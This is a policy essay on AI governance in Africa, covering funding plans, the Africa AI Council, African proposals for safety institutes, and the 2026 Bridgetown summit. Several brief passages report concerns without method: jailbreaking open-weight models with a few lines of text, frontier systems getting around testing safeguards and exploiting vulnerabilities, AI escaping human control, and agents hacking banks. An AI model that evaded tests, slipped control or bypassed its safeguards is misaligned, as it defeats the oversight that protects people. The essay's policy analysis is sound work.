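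The fund's $60 billion target may be part of the trouble. Munga and Quansah cite an estimate that Africa needs more than $7 billion to fix its shortages of data, computing and skills. The target is more than eight times that figure, though the estimate is a minimum and the fund's scope may be wider. More than 20 African countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to African Development Bank figures that News Ghana cites. A smaller fund with money in it would do more for the regional computing centers that Sharma and Munga want.

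Other funds and plans have since appeared. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, and in October their officials were meeting to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). In November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* that the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, had proposed a separate $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion. These overlapping appeals may make it harder to pool money, which was the purpose of the original fund.

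The Africa AI Council has made more progress, though slowly. Benamara (2025) reported in *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future* that Smart Africa would present the council's 15 members at the Kigali summit. Their names came out seven months late, in allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven are ministers, including those from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The eight independent members include managers from Google and Microsoft, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, and specialists in African language technology.

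The Council can make recommendations but not rules. Google's seat gives the Council a contact inside a frontier developer, but a regional managing director is unlikely to decide how Google tests its models. The Council may also be slow to criticize its members' employers, especially on the foreign dependence that African governments say they want to reduce.

On December 1, 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance announced a group of policymakers and experts to help the Council with specific problems. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) lists the Council's six working groups: infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. Safety has no group of its own, though it could come under governance. The announcement gave no dates for the first projects.

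Accounts of Carnegie's part in the Council differ. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo write in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025) that Carnegie joined two African organizations, Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and Kenya's Qhala, in developing the Council's strategy and providing its secretariat. The announcement that Benamara reported three months earlier named only the two African partners. Carnegie may have joined later. In *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment's Africa Program calls itself a "thought partner with Smart Africa" and describes joint work on a model AI policy for African governments, but doesn't mention the Council.

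Munga's employer clearly has a working relationship with Smart Africa, though the secretariat role is unclear. The relationship gives her a close view of how African ministers think. It also means that when she recommends the Council as a partner for India, or Smart Africa as a partner for Washington, she is recommending organizations close to her employer's work.

### Access to models and a say over them

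Most of Munga's proposals would improve access. Shared chips, subsidies, training and finance would help African developers build and adapt AI, but these measures would not require frontier developers to change what they do.

Access to computing power can still lead to influence. With time on the South African machines, a researcher in Lusaka could test an open-weight model in Bemba and publish its failures. More chips wouldn't give the researcher the same access to closed models.

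Governments could take her ideas on joint regulation and standards further by setting shared conditions for buying AI systems. A developer might ignore a testing rule from Malawi alone. If fifteen countries refused to buy any system without published error rates in their main languages, the developer would have to run the tests or lose the sales. Sharma and Munga say that regional cooperation can strengthen countries' bargaining power with technology companies, but they mainly have in mind shared infrastructure, data and research, and don't extend the idea to model safety.

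Kenya has since dealt directly with a developer, signing a joint declaration in September 2026 with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Nyambura, in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, reports that it covers skills, research, safety and public-sector uses. The signing came days after Anthropic named Kenya in a report on threats, as Whitehead (2026) noted in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*. If the declaration led to Kenyan researchers testing new models before release, and to Anthropic fixing the problems they found, Kenya would have more say over a frontier model than any of Munga's proposals would give it. Few other African governments are as well placed to ask for this, which is a reason for asking together.

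## Does her approach leave out risks that other African writers put first?

Risks and harms come fifth on Munga's list of issues for the UN-backed commission, and most of her proposals are about access to AI. Other African researchers start with the risks, though they disagree about which matter most. Some worry about systems that escape human control, others about a credit-scoring program that rejects market traders. They aren't replying to Munga, although *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites the World Bank blog post she co-wrote to support its own point that African leaders have something to add to debates on safety.

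### Highly capable AI

Cecil Abungu of the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, has co-written several papers on the most extreme risks. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that outdo the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. Such a system could pursue goals that conflict with human values and do serious damage around the world, including in countries that never bought it.

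African countries may also be less able to absorb the damage. Segun and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Abungu and four others, argue that the risks to African communities are no less urgent where AI adoption is low, and could be more severe because resources are short. For example, an attack that shuts down mobile payments for a week does more harm in a country where most people keep their money on their phones.

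The bolder claim in the 2023 paper is that some Global South countries could influence whether highly capable AI turns out badly. One way is by hosting the computers used to train it. India, for example, can set conditions on training done in Indian data centers. This gives African countries little influence today, because the continent has few data centers and a developer who dislikes one country's conditions can look for another country.

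Abungu and colleagues also point to human feedback. Developers pay people, many of them in poorer countries, to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the answers those people prefer. A government could require the contractors who employ these workers to report what kinds of systems the workers are helping to train. But developers can move this work to another country, and they already use AI models to do some of the rating. Kenya would have more leverage if India and the Philippines adopted the same rule.

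Someone in the Global South could modify a powerful open model into a dangerous one, so local law would matter. This argument has become stronger since 2023, now that a few lines of text can get around the safeguards of an open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, a law in Ghana can only stop people in Ghana, and anyone elsewhere can download the same model.

International rules are the remaining route, and the most realistic one for African countries. Abungu and colleagues draw on two precedents. Developing countries argued in climate talks that a fast move to low-carbon energy would hold back their growth, and in patent disputes that public health should come before intellectual property. Both arguments affected the rules. African states hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, or 28%, and can use them without having any chips. But the Assembly's resolutions don't bind American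 or Chinese developers.

The 2023 paper also raises the possibility that Global South governments could come to argue that highly capable AI is crucial for their development, which would give them a reason to oppose limits on it. Munga's case for diffusion doesn't require that argument, since her best example is a small model that fits on a phone. But a minister who wants more AI in schools and clinics could easily end up defending the most dangerous systems as well.

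### When a safe model causes harm

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organization, sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help build a weapon. Deployment risk comes from how institutions use the system in a particular society.

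Her examples of deployment risk include a digital identity program that citizens can't meaningfully refuse and a welfare system that offers no appeal. She also cites the UN scientific panel's finding that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model can pass every frontier safety test and still make that mistake if no one tested it in the patient's language.

Orembo accepts that the frontier risks are legitimate. Her complaint is that the usual remedies assume working courts, well-resourced regulators and an active press.

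Suppose a lender publishes a transparency report showing that its credit-scoring system wrongly rejects one in five informal traders. In some countries, a journalist would write about the figure, the data protection authority would demand an explanation, and a rejected trader could sue, so the lender would fix the system because leaving it alone would be expensive. Where the authority has no investigators and a lawsuit costs more than the loan, the lender can publish the same report without fixing the system.

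Risk tiers have a similar weakness. A law might put credit scoring in a high-risk tier and require a human to review each rejection. Someone has to check that the lender chose the right tier and that the reviewers exist. The trader also needs records to contest the decision, and informal work leaves few. Orembo adds that importing such rules can create new harms. For instance, an unverified official "low risk" label could lead a ministry to trust a product it would otherwise have tested first.

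Munga hopes for binding AI law. If Orembo is right, a statute like the one Nigeria is drafting will protect people only as well as the agency that enforces it, so the agency's budget matters as much as the law's wording.

The distinction between the two kinds of risk is useful, but many harms involve both. A model's poor Hausa is a weakness of the model that its developer could measure before release. Conversely, the damage from a model that is good at hacking depends on who is defending the target. A bank without a trained security team may lose its customers' savings in an attack that such a team might have contained in an afternoon.

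Orembo wants a regional safety institute operating through the African Union. Africa's 54 countries differ greatly in their resources, and few could build a sophisticated testing body alone. A shared institute could pool the continent's specialists, test imported systems in African languages and contribute to international benchmarks. It would build on the African Union's existing data framework and AI strategy. Civil society groups would play a central role because they often hear about harms before officials do.

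Her criticism of transparency reports applies to this institute too, since its findings would also need somebody to act on them. Ministries could do so without waiting for the courts, by refusing to buy systems that fail its tests. Getting access to unreleased models is harder, because existing institutes depend on companies' permission and companies have less reason to give it to a new African body. The institute could begin with open-weight models, which it could test without anyone's permission.

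### An African agenda, and who would carry it out

Segun and colleagues cover both kinds of risk. Their white paper applies the 2025 International AI Safety Report's three risk categories (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) to Africa. It then reviews national strategies and the African Union's continental strategy to see what governments are doing.

Under malicious use, it describes activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, and in Uganda, where police said such cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. It also reports that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war. The systemic risks it lists include job losses, dependence on foreign companies, scarce compute and environmental costs.

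Some of the evidence about AI is weak. Nigeria's 2022 request for back-end access to Twitter concerned the deletion of posts. The false stories about Covid-19 and Ebola that the paper mentions and the altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election spread before today's chatbots existed. These cases show that disinformation and surveillance were already serious problems in Africa, and it is reasonable to expect AI to make them cheaper. Ghana provides more direct evidence, though from a small operation. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organization that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own posts around the presidential election.

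The review of governments is more telling. Only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Segun and colleagues propose five actions:

- a policy approach that starts with the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages
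- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

The language benchmarks look like the best place to start, because researchers could build them before any government agrees to found an institute, and developers anywhere could use them.

Using the safety report's categories helps African researchers communicate with the people who run the institutes, but it also makes their agenda depend on choices made elsewhere. An African agenda that copied the narrower 2026 edition would leave out environmental harm and the shortage of compute.

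Writing for Brookings in 2025, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo proposed a regional AI safety task force under the Africa AI Council. The task force would need fewer resources than a full institute and could communicate directly with the ministers on the Council, but so far none of the Council's working groups is devoted to safety.

The other plan is already under way. The Global South AI Safety Research Network launched in New Delhi in February 2026, at a session where Philip Thigo and Urvashi Aneja spoke. A network of researchers doesn't depend on national institutes and can publish its findings without waiting for ministers, but it has no authority over companies or buyers.

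A country may not need an AI safety institute to join the governments' network. Kenya is a member, yet Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated institute. Other African governments could ask to join without one too, though a member without a laboratory will have trouble contributing to technical work.

Support for an African institution comes from a fairly small group of people. Abungu and Wiaterek helped write both the Brookings article and the white paper, and one of the white paper's authors works with Orembo at Research ICT Africa. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but African governments have not yet funded it.

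### Does capacity have to come first?

Munga shares more concerns with these writers than the order of her list suggests. Like Segun and colleagues, she worries about governments that use technology to track down critics, and like Orembo, she objects to models that don't reflect African languages and realities. But her list leaves out election deepfakes, biological weapons and loss of control, and her main proposals don't include an African body that tests models.

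There is a good practical argument for her emphasis. If the African Union founded an institute to test a medical chatbot in Luganda, the institute would need Luganda-speaking clinicians to write the questions, engineers to run the tests, and chips and steady electricity. The shortages of compute and electricity that Munga describes can keep a clinic from using the chatbot, and they also make it hard to check whether the chatbot is safe. There is also less deployment risk where hardly anyone uses AI.

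This argument supports investing in capacity, but it doesn't show that safety work has to wait. Testing a model takes far less compute than training one, and an institute in Kampala or Nairobi could test a model on thousands of questions in Luganda long before every village has electricity.

Low adoption also gives little protection against the most severe risks. A criminal with an AI agent can break into a bank that uses no AI, if the bank is online. A dangerous virus designed with AI would spread through towns without electricity too, and would probably kill more people where hospitals are weakest.

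Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, made this point in November 2026. Models may come from a couple of places, he said, but "the risk can travel anywhere and the capacity is not there". According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. With over 80 high-income countries and about 25 low-income ones, that works out at roughly six teams per rich country and one for every four poor ones. Training a few more teams would cost much less than a power grid, and they would also help against ordinary hackers.

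### The Bridgetown summit

Gill spoke shortly before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on November 23, 2026. The summit is a useful test of whether only rich countries worry about the risks of advanced AI. Global Issues reported beforehand that the organizers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, members of the UN scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. More than 250 people took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report by 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

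The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, although the organizers had planned no negotiated text. The call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

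António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used the occasion to ask member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it, including common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't otherwise take part. Gill had already said of the proposal that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and no government took on a new obligation in Bridgetown.

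The concern with frontier models came partly from Europe. In September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister warned of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the eve of the summit, 32 states had signed. Finland's minister said afterwards that the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

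But the worry extends beyond Europe. Gill said 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The World Bank classes fewer than 90 economies as high-income, so at least 45 of those leaders came from countries outside that group. The figure covers concerns of every kind, so some of them were probably more afraid of missing out on AI than of AI itself.

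Guterres gave a weaker figure. According to allAfrica, he said that 111 of the countries at the UN's July dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because UNESCO and the General Assembly had both taken up AI years or months before.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made the most specific demands. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and that the switch "has to be a condition of the sale."

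Such a switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought began to malfunction. It would not stop an attacker abroad or an open-weight model on someone's laptop, so liability is the more useful of the two demands when the harm comes from outside. Barbados would also struggle to enforce either demand. President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they can enter a market. But France belongs to a market of about 450 million people, while Barbados has fewer than 300,000, and a company could stop selling there. Most African countries are larger, but they would still do better to set such conditions together.

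Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whom Munga cites on the race for diffusion, also spoke by video. He said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft profits from that spread, and he didn't explain how safety would catch up.

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people. That supports Munga's concern with skills and compute, and the summit's regional chip pools closely resemble what she and Sharma recommend. But Mottley also wanted the companies that build frontier models to be held accountable for the damage they cause, and a government can ask for that even if it has no data centers.
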